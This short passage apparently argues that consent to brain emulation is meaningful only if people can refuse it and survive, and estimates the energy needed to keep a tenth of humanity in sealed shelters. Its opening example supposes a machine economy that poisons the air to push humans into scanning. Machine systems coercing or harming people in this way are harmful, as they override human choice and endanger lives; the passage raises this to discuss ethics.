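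Accepting a brain scan would not be voluntary if the machine economy offering it had poisoned the air, even if the scan worked perfectly. A robbery victim can also choose between handing over money and being killed, but nobody calls the payment voluntary. Consent to one scan also doesn't cover every later copy or alteration, and young children can't consent to any of it.

Consent to emulation would mean more if people could refuse it and still live. If a tenth of humanity chose to keep their bodies, supporting them in the most energy-efficient sealed shelters would take about 8 percent of the energy used today. If energy use grew a hundredfold, that would be less than a tenth of a percent of the total, so an economy rich enough to emulate everyone else could easily supply it.
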